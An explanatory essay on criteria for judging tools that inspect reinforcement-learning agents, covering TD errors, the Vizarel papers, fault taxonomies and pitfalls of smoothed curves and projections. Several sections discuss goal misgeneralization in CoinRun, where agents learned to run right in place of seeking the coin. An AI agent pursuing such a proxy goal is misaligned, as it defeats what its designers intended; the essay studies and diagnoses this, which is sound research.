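# How to judge tools for understanding reinforcement-learning agents

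## What a reinforcement-learning agent is and what there is to inspect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a web browser, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Nobody writes down what the agent should do in each situation. The finished agent is usually a neural network, which is a large set of numbers, and even its makers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do next or why.

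Researchers study agents with tools such as plots of training runs, interactive visualisations and procedures that explain single decisions. Judging these tools is separate from judging the agents. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) proposes judging the tools by their descriptive, evaluative and generative power, three criteria from research on user interfaces. Applying any criterion requires knowing what there is to see in an agent, which depends on how training works.

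### The training loop

At each step of training, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward and the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Many policies are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible action, and the agent samples its action according to those probabilities.

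The state an agent receives can look nothing like what a person watches. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to balance a pendulum upright. The agent gets three numbers (the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and its speed of rotation), while the researcher watches a drawing of the pendulum. The agent's view may also be incomplete. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the stretch in front of it, and two different corridors can look the same.

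Most tasks divide into episodes, such as one game or one attempt at the maze. The agent's job is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a small incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count.

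Many agents contain a second network, the critic, which estimates the return to be expected from a state. Write $V(s)$ for that estimate. Every step provides a check on it, because there is now an actual reward in hand and a fresh estimate for the state the agent has reached. The gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic's estimate is 5 for the current state and 6 for the next, and the step brings no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD error is 0 + 5.94 − 5 = 0.94. The result is better than the first estimate implied, so training raises that estimate by a fraction of the error and makes the policy more likely to repeat the action. A large TD error means that the critic's estimates are inconsistent at that point, not that the agent acted badly there.

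Some algorithms learn only from the current policy's recent steps. Others store every step (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. They can reuse each step many times, and the samples are less alike than consecutive steps would be. The buffer holds behaviour from many earlier versions of the policy, so someone inspecting it may be looking at old behaviour. It also holds actions that no version preferred, because agents explore. Under one common scheme, the agent takes a random action with some small probability and its best-rated action otherwise.

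A researcher can examine the policy at one point in training by loading a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent saved at that point, and making rollouts, which are recorded runs of that copy in its environment. One rollout is rarely enough. Deshpande and colleagues found that the rollouts have to cover a good part of the possible states, or the diagnosis will be based on only a small part of the agent's behaviour.

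Each training run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random elements: the network's starting weights, the exploratory actions, and often the layout of the levels. The same method with a different seed produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one, so a finding about one agent may not hold for others trained by the same method.

### Why tools for supervised learning fit badly

Much of the software for inspecting neural networks was developed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Reinforcement learning differs, according to Deshpande and colleagues, in that a policy collects its own data, whereas a supervised model has no effect on its dataset. As the policy changes, the agent goes to different places, and the next round of training uses what it finds there. If the agent never opens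 a certain door, it gets no data on what lies behind it, and someone who does not know about the door will not notice the gap in a chart of the collected data.

The targets an agent learns from also change during training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the label "cat" stays fixed while the model changes, but an agent updates its value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, so a mistake can spread backwards to earlier states. A falling training error, the most familiar sign of progress in machine learning, is therefore unreliable here. The error can fall because the agent has settled into a small, familiar part of the game, and it can rise because the agent has just reached somewhere new. The constant change can also harm the network. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) links it to dormant neurons and a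 loss of effective capacity, neither of which a plot of rewards shows directly.

Rewards also arrive late. In a supervised task, every example has its own right answer, so a tool can list the examples the model got wrong. An agent that plays for 500 steps and then wins gets a single reward for all 500 decisions. Some of those decisions helped, many made no difference and a few were probably mistakes, but a tool can't tell which were which from the reward alone.

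The return is a sum, so it also doesn't show how the agent earned it. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) claim in *RLInspect* that reward can appear to rise while the agent gets worse. Their example, an agent that balances a pole on a cart, supports a weaker claim. Between roughly episodes 650 and 670, the rewards became more erratic, but the useful clue was in the gradients (the signals that adjust the network's weights), which had shrunk almost to zero.

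Networks that behave identically can still differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks from different seeds to imitate the same expert decisions, using supervised learning rather than reward. They used a model checker, a program that works through the states a policy can reach, to confirm that several of the networks acted identically on a given task. Some of these networks still relied on different features of the state, as measured by saliency maps, which score each input by how much a small change in it would alter the output. These differences mattered when the environment changed, as a combination of such networks was then more robust than the individual ones.

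The older tools are still of some use. Deshpande and colleagues call them inapplicable to reinforcement learning, which is too strong, since they acknowledge in the same paper that existing tools plot cumulative reward, TD errors and action values. But these plots don't let a user trace a bump in the curve to the states and actions behind it.

### When the agent is a language model

Language models are now trained with reinforcement learning too. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two setups. In the older one, the model gets a prompt, writes one answer and receives one score, so the episode has a single step. In the newer one, called agentic, the model works through many steps and calls tools such as a search engine. The state is then the history of the interaction, as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines it, and an action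 is a stretch of text, a code edit or a tool call. The reward usually comes at the end from a grader, which is either an automatic check of the answer or another model that scores it. A researcher can inspect the transcripts, including the tool calls, the tools' replies and the grader's scores. These are easier to read than a table of joint angles, but the reward still comes late. *TRACE* (2026) notes that an outcome score can rank a successful run above a failed one but doesn't distinguish useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within a run.

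The agent may also have no critic to inspect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the dominant algorithm for this kind of training, includes one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each against the rest of the group. The training record then has no TD errors, and there are new ways to misread it. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), a visualisation of such training, shows a step at which a small model solved an easy arithmetic puzzle in every sample. All the rewards were 1.00, so no answer rated better or worse than the others, and the model learned nothing from that prompt.

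### Three kinds of tool

General dashboards, such as Weights & Biases, record and plot training runs of any machine-learning model. During training, the researcher's code sends Weights & Biases numbers such as the reward and the loss, which it plots as curves, with different runs side by side. Cho and colleagues, who recommend their own tool, complain that Weights & Biases presents so many metrics that it is hard to isolate what any single part of the algorithm contributed.

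Tools built for reinforcement learning are designed around the training loop. RLInspect makes interactive plots of the states an agent has visited, the actions it chose, the network's gradients and the rewards. Vizarel, which Deshpande and colleagues built, is another tool of this kind.

An explanation method is a procedure that takes an agent and produces an account of its behaviour, such as a heat map, a text or a selection of video clips. It need not be software with a screen. *ReShap* (2026), for example, estimates how much each feature of the state contributed to the policy's decision. These kinds of tool overlap, since a dashboard can display a heat map that an explanation method computed, but they tend to fail differently. A dashboard's usual fault is to leave things out, because it plots numbers that training produced anyway, whereas an explanation method computes something new about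 the agent, which can be false.

### Two agents and a coin

In an invented example, two agents play a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for touching a coin. Nothing else brings reward, and touching the coin ends the episode. In training the coin always lies at the right-hand end. One agent, the coin-seeker, has learned to seek the coin, and the other, the right-goer, has learned to go right. Both collect the coin every time, by the same route. If the route takes 20 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, each earns a return of $10 \times 0.99^{19}$, or about 8.3. Their return curves are identical, and a film of one agent on a training level could be mistaken for a film of the other. If the coin is then moved to a ledge halfway along, the coin-seeker climbs up to it and the right-goer runs past underneath.

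Some real agents have behaved like the right-goer. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. Success rates on the altered levels also need careful interpretation, because a character that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a script that just moved and jumped rightwards.

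The problem is in the levels, so plotting the returns better would not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the reason. Here, "get the coin" is the true goal and "go right" is the proxy. A level fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels never discourages the proxy, and no amount of data on returns will distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that plays optimally for going right.

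Adding a few levels that distinguish the goals barely changes the curve. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and one level in a hundred distinguishes the goals, an agent that just goes right loses at most 0.01 in average return, a difference easily hidden by the noise of an ordinary training run. But those few levels can change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

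A critic's value estimates can mislead us about the policy's goal. In the CoinRun agent, the critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there made no discernible difference, and this suggests that the agent heads for the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, even though the critic rated the spot just before the wall highest.

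## The three criteria and how to turn them into tests

In his 2004 paper *Designing Interaction, not Interfaces*, the computer scientist Michel Beaudouin-Lafon asked why personal computers still had the windows, icons and menus of the 1984 Macintosh when their memory had grown 2,000-fold. Researchers had invented better techniques, but mostly as one-off designs that developers could not easily transfer to their own products. He argued that developers needed interaction models, which are frameworks that guide the design of interactive software. A model can be as broad as a few principles or as detailed as a company's style guide, and designers use it from the start of a project.

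He proposed three criteria for judging such a model:

- descriptive power: how wide a range of "existing interfaces" the model can describe;
- evaluative power: how well it helps people judge between several "design alternatives";
- generative power: how well it can "help designers create new designs".

Generative power means that the model leads human designers to consider a wider range of solutions, not that a computer produces designs automatically.

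According to Beaudouin-Lafon, a good model has to balance generality, which gives it descriptive power, concreteness, which gives it evaluative power, and openness, which gives it generative power. Broad principles tend to describe well but do little for evaluation or invention, while detailed rules tend to be better for invention but poor for description and evaluation. He gives no measurements for these ratings, and one doesn't quite fit his account of concreteness, since style guides are very concrete but he rates them poor for evaluation. Perhaps this is because a designer can use a rule about where the OK button goes to check whether a dialog box complies, but not to compare the dialog box with something quite different.

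### The criteria applied to instrumental interaction

In *Instrumental Interaction*, Beaudouin-Lafon (2000) had already tried an earlier version of the criteria, with "comparative" in place of "evaluative", on his own model. The model is based on the observation that people mostly act on the world through tools, such as pens and screwdrivers, and do the same on a screen. A scrollbar, for example, is an instrument that turns the user's dragging into a command that moves the document.

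For descriptive power, he showed that the model covers menus, dialog boxes and scrollbars as well as newer techniques such as see-through tool palettes and augmented reality. His evidence is a set of examples he chose himself.

For evaluative power, he defined three properties by which a designer can compare instruments:

- The degree of indirection is the distance in space and time between an instrument and the object it acts on. A dialog box can be far from the text it changes, and nothing happens until the user clicks OK.
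- The degree of integration is the number of dimensions the instrument controls divided by the number the input device provides. A scrollbar moves in one dimension and a mouse in two, so the ratio is 1/2. A panner, which moves a page in any direction, has a ratio of 1.
- The degree of conformance, which the 2000 paper calls compatibility, is the similarity between the user's action and the object's response. It is high for dragging an icon and low for a scrollbar, because pulling the scrollbar down moves the document up.

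These properties are meant to help people choose an instrument, not to sort good ones from bad. Beaudouin-Lafon points out, for example, that a light switch is more convenient at a distance from the bulb. But he also concludes that a panner is more efficient than two scrollbars, based on the ratios and the extra effort of switching between the scrollbars. That is probably right, but only timing people at the task would confirm it. Tools for understanding agents raise the same difficulty, since a number can differ between two agents without showing which is better.

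Beaudouin-Lafon's example of generative power is a tool for lining up shapes in a drawing. A designer who thinks in dialog boxes asks how the user should set the options of an "align" command, while one who thinks in instruments asks how the user could create an alignment and keep it. The second question led him and his collaborators to the magnetic guideline, a line that the user places in the drawing and attaches shapes to, so that they move when it moves. This is better evidence than a general claim to inspire people, because it includes a new tool and an account of how the model led to it. But one success doesn't show whether the same designers would have found the tool without the model.

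### From models to tools

Other researchers have mostly applied the criteria to frameworks, as he did. In *An Interaction Model for Visualizations Beyond the Desktop*, Jansen and Dragicevic (2013) extended instrumental interaction to visualisations and used the result to describe systems and compare designs. Bruckner (2018) modelled how directly people interact with visualisations, demonstrated the model's descriptive and evaluative uses, and briefly discussed its generative use.

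The evidence behind such claims varies. *A Design Space for Multiscale Visualization* (2024) presents a design space, which is a structured list of the choices open to a designer. Before the final changes to the list, it could already describe every example in a further, systematically collected set. This was a proper test, because an example that didn't fit would have counted against the design space. The paper's case for generative power is weaker, resting partly on the small number of strategies it reduces the choices to, and it leaves evaluative power for future work. *Representational Fidelity in Didactic Visualization* (2026) claims strong descriptive power and generative potential for a framework for images used in teaching, but leaves open whether the framework helps designers find ideas faster or justify their choices better. *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*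 (2021) bases its claim of evaluative power on a study of blind and sighted readers, who preferred different kinds of chart description.

In 2020, the two papers on Vizarel made a larger change by applying the criteria to software instead of frameworks. Deshpande and Schneider (2020), in *Vizarel*, proposed the criteria for evaluating interaction in visualisation systems, and the follow-up by Deshpande and colleagues proposed them for visualisation systems in general. Both papers credit the 2004 source and describe the criteria as "adapted here for relevance". The adaptation consists of a few deletions. The papers shortened "design alternatives" to "alternatives" and removed "designers" from "help designers create new designs". They left the definition of descriptive power unchanged, including the phrase "existing interfaces".

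That phrase doesn't suit the new subject. Both papers say that existing tools focus mainly on descriptive power, and their examples are plots of cumulative reward, TD error and action values. Such plots describe no interfaces, so they would have no descriptive power if the phrase were read literally. Descriptive power must therefore mean the power to describe an agent and its training. This is a sensible criterion, but it measures how much a tool shows about one agent rather than how many designs a framework fits.

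Both papers also claim that existing tools have too little evaluative and generative power, or none, but neither tests this by comparing tools systematically. Deshpande and colleagues review earlier visualisation tools and methods for explaining agents, but they don't score any of them, or Vizarel, on the three criteria.

The papers list questions that a good tool should help answer, such as what sequence of events produces the agent's behaviour and how the distribution of visited states changes during training. These are mostly requests for better description, since a tool that can't show where the agent has been lacks descriptive power. Deshpande and Schneider's list also included a question about changing the agent, which was how to get the intended behaviour instead, but the follow-up omits it. The examples therefore support the complaint that the tools of 2020 described too little, which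 is different from the complaint the papers make.

Whether those tools lacked evaluative power depends on which alternatives are being compared. A dashboard that plots the rewards of two training runs on the same axes helps its user choose between the runs if reward measures what the user cares about, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two dashboards.

### The restatement of 2021

*Generative Theories of Interaction* (Beaudouin-Lafon, Bødker and Mackay, 2021) restates the criteria as three lenses for looking at technology. The analytical lens describes how people currently use a system. The critical lens identifies what works and what doesn't, given the users' needs and circumstances. The constructive lens is for finding new ideas in response to the criticism. The paper calls these lenses similar to the descriptive, evaluative and generative power of the original model.

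Their account of StickyLines, a later version of the magnetic guideline, shows how the lenses work together. They observed people who draw Petri nets, a type of process diagram, and found that these users spent up to 25% of their time aligning and realigning shapes. Their criticism was that the usual align command leaves no object for the user to adjust. A graphic designer who nudges a logo until it looks centred has to repeat the nudge after the next alignment. StickyLines keeps the shapes attached and stores the nudge as an object that the user can copy or delete. In their evaluation, StickyLines was up to 40% faster than the traditional commands.

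The 2004 paper presents the three powers as separate, and a model may gain one at the expense of another. In the restatement, Beaudouin-Lafon and colleagues describe the lenses as building on each other, with analysis supporting criticism and criticism supporting construction. The steps depend on each other in the same way when studying agents. A researcher who can't see that the agent ran past the coin has no reason to judge it a failure or to change its training.

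It also shows that you can evaluate something without comparing it to an alternative. The authors interviewed lawyers who wrote contracts and patents in Microsoft Word, and found that many avoided the global search-and-replace command because they couldn't easily check what it had done. This is a criticism of Word based on what those lawyers needed. Similarly, someone with a single trained agent wants to know whether it is good enough for a particular job.

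Finally, comparing the tool to a lens separates the tool from the agent, which the Vizarel definitions conflate. The researcher looks through the tool at the agent, so the tool has to describe the agent, and other interfaces are irrelevant.

The lenses don't include a scoring method. Beaudouin-Lafon and colleagues acknowledge that their theories can't guarantee better designs and that the field still needs ways to measure how effective such theories are. Their own evidence, which they describe as informal, includes years of teaching in which outside juries assessed their students' designs.

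### Definitions and pass conditions for agent tools

A tool can help its user choose between agents or between training methods, and the scorer has to decide which choice is meant before scoring the tool for evaluative power. If the choice is between two agents, the evidence applies only to those two trained copies. If it is between two training methods, the evidence has to cover several seeds of each, because one method can produce both good and bad agents. The 2004 wording is closest to a third choice, between two designs for a tool, but making that comparison is the scorer's job.

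"New designs" is just as ambiguous. It could mean a new view (such as a plot of the agent's distance from the coin), a whole new tool, or a change to training. The Vizarel papers suggest more than one of these, since users can combine plots into new views and also modify the training and run it again. A tool may support one kind of new design without supporting another. A programmable dashboard may make it easy to create new plots without helping users find what is wrong with the agent, while a fixed heat map may lead them to a good repair even though they can't change the map. A score is fair only if the evaluator states which kind of new design it covers.

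| Criterion | Meaning for a tool that shows agents | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive power | How much of what matters about the agent and its training the tool can show | The tool can show every item on a list that the user wrote for a particular question before opening the tool |
| Evaluative power | How far the tool helps its user judge between agents or training methods, or judge one agent against a requirement | The tool reveals a difference or a failure that someone has established by other means, and reports no difference between two copies of the same agent |
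| Generative power | How far the tool helps its user create a new view, a new tool or a change to training | Users create something with the tool that works when they test it, and similar users without the tool do worse |

These conditions are stricter than anything in the 2004 or 2020 papers, which set no thresholds. The user has to write the list first because otherwise it tends to become a list of what the tool already shows, and any tool would pass. The comparison between identical copies guards against chance. Rollouts of the same agent can differ, and a tool that treats those differences as meaningful will rate one agent above the other in any pair, even when the two are identical. For training methods, the equivalent check is to train agents by one method with different seeds, split them into two groups, and compare the groups.

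Suppose a user wants to know whether an agent is a coin-seeker or a right-goer. The user's list then contains the agent's route and the coin's position on levels where the coin isn't at the right-hand end. A return curve shows neither. A video of a training level shows both, but only with the coin in its usual place. A tool passes if it can load a checkpoint into an altered level and play the rollouts.

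Average return on the training levels has no evaluative power here, because it is the same for both agents. The success rate on altered levels is better but can still mislead. Suppose the coin lies on the right-goer's path in 55 of 100 altered levels. The right-goer then succeeds 55% of the time and could be mistaken for a clumsy coin-seeker. It never collects the coin on the other 45 levels, so a user can tell the two agents apart with a tool that shows those levels separately.

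*CoinRun* ran into the same problem. It suggests that its trained agent may have slightly outperformed the rightward script because the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Comparing two agents in the same situation was more informative. The standard agent stayed stuck, while an agent that had continued learning on the altered levels without any information about reward went back for the coin.

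To show generative power, a tool must also help users find a repair. A user who watches the right-goer pass beneath the coin might guess that the training levels never distinguished the two goals, and might start moving the coin during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level. This is good evidence that the repair works, but not that any particular tool helps people find it. To test a tool's contribution, an experimenter could give the faulty agent to two groups of researchers, provide only one group with the tool, and count how many in each group find a repair that works.

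### What the criteria omit

None of the three definitions requires a tool to be accurate. This omission mattered less for interaction models, because a designer can check a description of a scrollbar by looking at one. Nobody can check a picture of a neural network's reasoning that way. A tool could therefore display something for every item on the user's list and be wrong about several. It could also be right about one part of the agent and misleading about another, as a map of the critic's values would have been for the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained.

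*Counterfactual Thinking* (2022), a paper on design theory, holds that a theory is more useful to designers when its thought experiments are more valid and lead more reliably to good outcomes. The paper is about theories rather than software, but the same standard suits a tool for understanding agents. If a heat map suggests that an agent is attending to a coin, it implies that the agent will behave differently when the coin moves, and the user can test this by moving the coin.

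The definitions also leave out success in use, because each concerns a tool's ability to help and not whether it helped anyone. Beaudouin-Lafon himself warned that designers can create terrible interfaces with a good model, and researchers can likewise draw false conclusions from accurate plots. Deshpande and colleagues walk through an example of debugging with Vizarel but report no study of people using it. Even a study with people may measure the wrong thing. *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* reports which chart descriptions readers preferred, but a reader can prefer a description without understanding the chart any better. Accuracy doesn't guarantee that a tool will help either, since *Representational Fidelity in Didactic Visualization* notes that technically correct pictures don't always help people learn.

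The last thing the three criteria omit is the effort of learning a new tool, which is odd because the 2004 paper opens with it. Beaudouin-Lafon describes pie menus, which arrange commands in a circle around the pointer. They work better than ordinary menus and take little time to learn, yet only a handful of applications used them. He explained this partly by saying that people won't switch to a radically new kind of interface unless the benefits seem to far outweigh the effort of learning it.

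Deshpande and Schneider address some of the work and computation that using an agent tool requires. They report that connecting Vizarel to a training program takes two lines of code, and they designed its data storage to limit the extra computation during training, though they don't measure the slowdown. The user also has to run enough rollouts and learn to read the plots. If a researcher can get an answer in ten minutes by moving the coin by hand and running a few rollouts, a tool that takes a week to learn needs to offer much more.

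## Checking what a tool shows and whether it is true

A tool can leave out the data that would answer a researcher's question, or it can have the data and still show something false. The first failure is much easier to detect, because the researcher only has to compare a list of questions with the data the tool stores.

### Questions and the data they need

Some of the questions come from the Vizarel papers, in which Deshpande and colleagues ask what leads to an agent's behaviour, how the states it visits change, what effect a noteworthy state has on the policy, and whether other states lead to similar outcomes. These questions apply to an agent that has learned something, whereas someone whose agent has learned nothing usually wants to find the mistake in the program.

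Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, searched 761 forum posts and bug reports for such mistakes and identified 27 faults of 11 types. In one case, an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart got stuck at a low reward. The program always took the action its network rated best and never a random one, so the agent never found out what other actions would do. A reward curve would show the developer that something was wrong, but it would take a record of random actions to show that the agent never took any. Of 19 practitioners surveyed, 89% had met this fault and 63% called it both serious and hard to fix.

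Three of those practitioners also mentioned badly formulated problems, including badly designed rewards, which Nikanjam and colleagues left out because they didn't consider them program faults. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) includes the reward function as one of its eight main categories. Its list of 48 types of fault, based on 2,787 posts and reports, keeps only six of the earlier 11. The lists differ partly because the first is for programmers who write an algorithm from scratch and the second is for those who use a ready-made library. Both also depend on judgement. Agreement between the raters for the second list was only 0.546, on a scale where 1 is perfect, until discussing their labels raised it to 0.926.

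The table combines the two kinds of question. A user should delete the rows that don't apply and add any that are missing. For example, neither taxonomy has an entry for training levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The closest entry is a fault in which every episode starts from the same state.

| Question | What the tool has to record | Source of the question |
|---|---|---|
| What sequence of events leads to the behaviour? | States, actions and rewards in order for whole episodes, with an image of each state | Deshpande and colleagues |
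| How do the visited states change during training? | A sample of states from every stage of training, each with its training step | Deshpande and colleagues |
| What effect does a noteworthy state have on the policy? | Checkpoints from before and after the agent met the state, and a second run without it | Deshpande and colleagues |
| What would produce the intended behaviour instead? | The settings and code of every run, including the failed ones | Deshpande and Schneider |
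| Is the agent exploring enough? | The exploration rate, and whether each action was random | Nikanjam and colleagues; Thomas and colleagues |
| Do episodes end when they should? | A flag on the last step, with the reason (success, failure or time limit) | Nikanjam and colleagues; Thomas and colleagues |
| Does the program update its networks at the right times? | The step of each update, and how far it moved each network's weights | Nikanjam and colleagues; Thomas and colleagues |
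| Does the reward match the goal? | Each component of the reward, before and after scaling | Thomas and colleagues |
| Does the replay buffer hold useful experience? | The buffer's size, the age of each entry, and how often training uses it | Thomas and colleagues |
| Does the agent pick actions in tests as it did in training? | Whether it samples from its probabilities or takes the most probable action | Thomas and colleagues |

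To score a tool, the user takes a real training run and looks for the data in each row. If the tool never recorded the data, it fails that row, however good its plots are. Some data is recorded only if the user adds code. For example, RLExplorer, a program that watches training and prints warnings, records rewards and states automatically, but users have to add a function call to record the exploration rate (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024, *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*). RLExplorer should get at most half a mark for the exploration rate, because the developer who forgot about exploration is also the one most likely to forget the call.

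Leaving one small item out of a record can hide a fault. The Vizarel papers define an entry in the replay buffer as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, with nothing to mark the end of an episode. The critic's target is normally the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At the last step no future rewards remain, so the target should be the reward alone, which is 10 for an agent that has just touched the coin. If the program doesn't detect that the episode has ended and the critic's estimate for the next state is 8, the target becomes 10 + 0.99 × 8, or 17.92. The four-part entry is the same whether the target is right or wrong, so nobody could find the fault by looking at it.

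Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 12 real faults from 11 forum posts, including one in which the program left the ends of episodes out of the buffer. RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of the 12. It missed a wrong calculation of the discounted reward and a missing piece of the network because it has no check for either. The sample is small, and all of it comes from three simple games. Recording the data added 16.2% to the running time on average, which matters more for a run that takes a month than for one that takes an hour.

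RLExplorer also raised warnings about things that the forum posts didn't mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues judged these warnings relevant to the main fault, but they couldn't measure the rate of false alarms. Some of the rules seem likely to produce false alarms. For example, one default check flags an agent that repeats an action more than 10 times, so it would flag an agent that correctly presses "right" for 20 steps to cross a level.

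A user who wants a harder test can plant a fault. Thomas and colleagues built their list partly for this purpose, and their software implements eight kinds of deliberate damage, such as a changed discount factor or exploration rate. To find out whether a set of test levels is demanding enough, they train ten normal agents and ten damaged ones in pairs with the same seeds, then compare how often the two members of each pair succeed. A user could also test a tool with these agents by giving a colleague the recorded data from a damaged run and asking whether anything in it reveals the fault.

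### Reading the critic's errors

Someone with the right data can still draw the wrong conclusion. In the Vizarel walkthrough, Deshpande and colleagues examine an agent that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They take the wide variation in the agent's TD errors as a sign that the critic overestimates the return, and suggest changing to an algorithm known to reduce overestimation.

A task with a known answer shows what is wrong with this inference. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value of every state is then 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. Now take a critic that gives 15 everywhere. Its TD error at each step is

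$$\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 15 - 15 = -0.5$$

The error never changes, so its variance is zero, yet the critic is 50% too high.

Now suppose the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average is still 1 and the true value is still 10. A critic that gives 10 everywhere is correct, but its TD error is 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 after one reward and 2 + 9 − 10 = +1 after the other. The critic has no bias, yet its TD error has high variance. High variance can come from noise in the game, and overestimation can occur without high variance.

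The average TD error is more informative, because a critic that is too high by a constant amount $b$ has an average error of $-(1-\gamma)b$. But this average is small when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 5 too high has an average error of only −0.05, which is easy to miss when the errors at individual steps are around plus or minus 1. Errors in different states can also cancel out. Even a TD error of zero at every recorded step doesn't prove that the critic is accurate, since its targets may depend on its estimates for actions the agent never tried.

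Vizarel makes the two critics in the example harder to distinguish because it plots the absolute TD error, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The absolute errors are 0.5 at every step for the overestimating critic and 1 at every step for the correct one. If the rescaling divides by the largest value, both plots are a flat line at 1. The plot no longer shows the sign of the error, which would have revealed the bias, or its size, which would have separated the critics. Vizarel also draws points with larger rescaled errors larger in its replay-buffer view, to direct users to the interesting ones, but the overestimating critic's points would all be the same size.

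The diagnosis of the HalfCheetah agent may still have been correct, since overestimation is a familiar problem with that type of algorithm. A researcher can check it by comparing the critic's estimates with measured returns. This means restarting the environment from a chosen state, running the policy, adding up the discounted rewards, and repeating this until the average is stable. In the example with noisy rewards, 50 steps capture more than 99% of the value. Single returns have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the average of 100 rollouts is accurate to about 0.2, and an overestimate of 5 would be obvious.

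Comparing a critic's estimates with measured returns is fair only if the returns use the same discount and reward scale as the critic's training and come from the policy the critic is meant to evaluate, not from old episodes in the replay buffer. A good tool would plot each estimate against its measured return and show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

Another of Vizarel's suggested readings needs a similar check. Deshpande and colleagues expect an agent's actions in similar states to vary less as it learns, and regard a narrowing distribution as promising. But Bouchoucha and colleagues list a sharp drop in the variety of actions as a symptom of a fault, because it can mean that the agent has stopped exploring and is pursuing only immediate reward. The plot can look the same in both cases, and the measured return would again help to tell them apart.

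### Smoothed curves and flattened points

Return curves are noisy, so many dashboards smooth them. In a common method, each plotted point is a weighted average of the previous plotted point and the new measurement. Suppose the previous point has a weight of 0.99, and an agent that has been earning 100 per episode earns nothing for ten episodes, then recovers. The smoothed curve falls only to $100 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 90, so a total collapse looks like a small dip.

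If the collapse is permanent, the smoothed curve takes 69 episodes to fall by half. The collapse then looks like a gradual decline, and someone investigating it may load a checkpoint from well after the event. So a user should check that the tool can display the unsmoothed values and shows how much smoothing it applies.

Projections are harder to check. A state may consist of thousands of numbers, too many to plot directly, so tools use methods such as t-SNE and UMAP to place similar states near each other on a flat map. Vizarel maps the replay buffer this way, and Deshpande and Schneider propose the map as a proxy for how diverse the buffer is.

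Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together, even when that distorts other distances. The gap between two clusters on the map, or the size of a cluster, may therefore mean little. t-SNE in particular tends to spread out dense groups. If a buffer holds 9,000 nearly identical steps and 1,000 varied ones, the repetitive steps can fill most of the map and make the buffer look diverse. The results also depend on the settings and on a random starting arrangement, and with some settings t-SNE can show clusters in data that is pure noise.

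The map also depends on what counts as similar. If the states are images, two of them can be close together even though the coin is in a different place, because the coin covers only a few pixels. A slight shift of the background, by contrast, changes thousands. Such a map could put the two most important situations on top of each other.

Repeating the projection with other seeds and settings is an easy first check, because a cluster that disappears was probably an artifact. To judge diversity, it's better to measure distances between the original states than distances on the map. A user can also add a group of states from altered levels and see whether they stand out. Comparing two checkpoints requires projecting their states together, since positions on two separate maps have no common scale.

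*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) recounts a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of brain research to a microprocessor whose workings were fully known. One of these tools reduces many measurements to a few dimensions. The results looked meaningful, but they didn't reveal how the chip was organised, even with perfect and unlimited data.

### Heat maps

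For agents that play from images, the most familiar explanation is a heat map of the pixels that most affected a decision. Some methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the network's output. Others blur or cover part of the image and measure the effect. Both approaches measure the influence of pixels, but people tend to interpret the maps in terms of objects and the agent's intentions.

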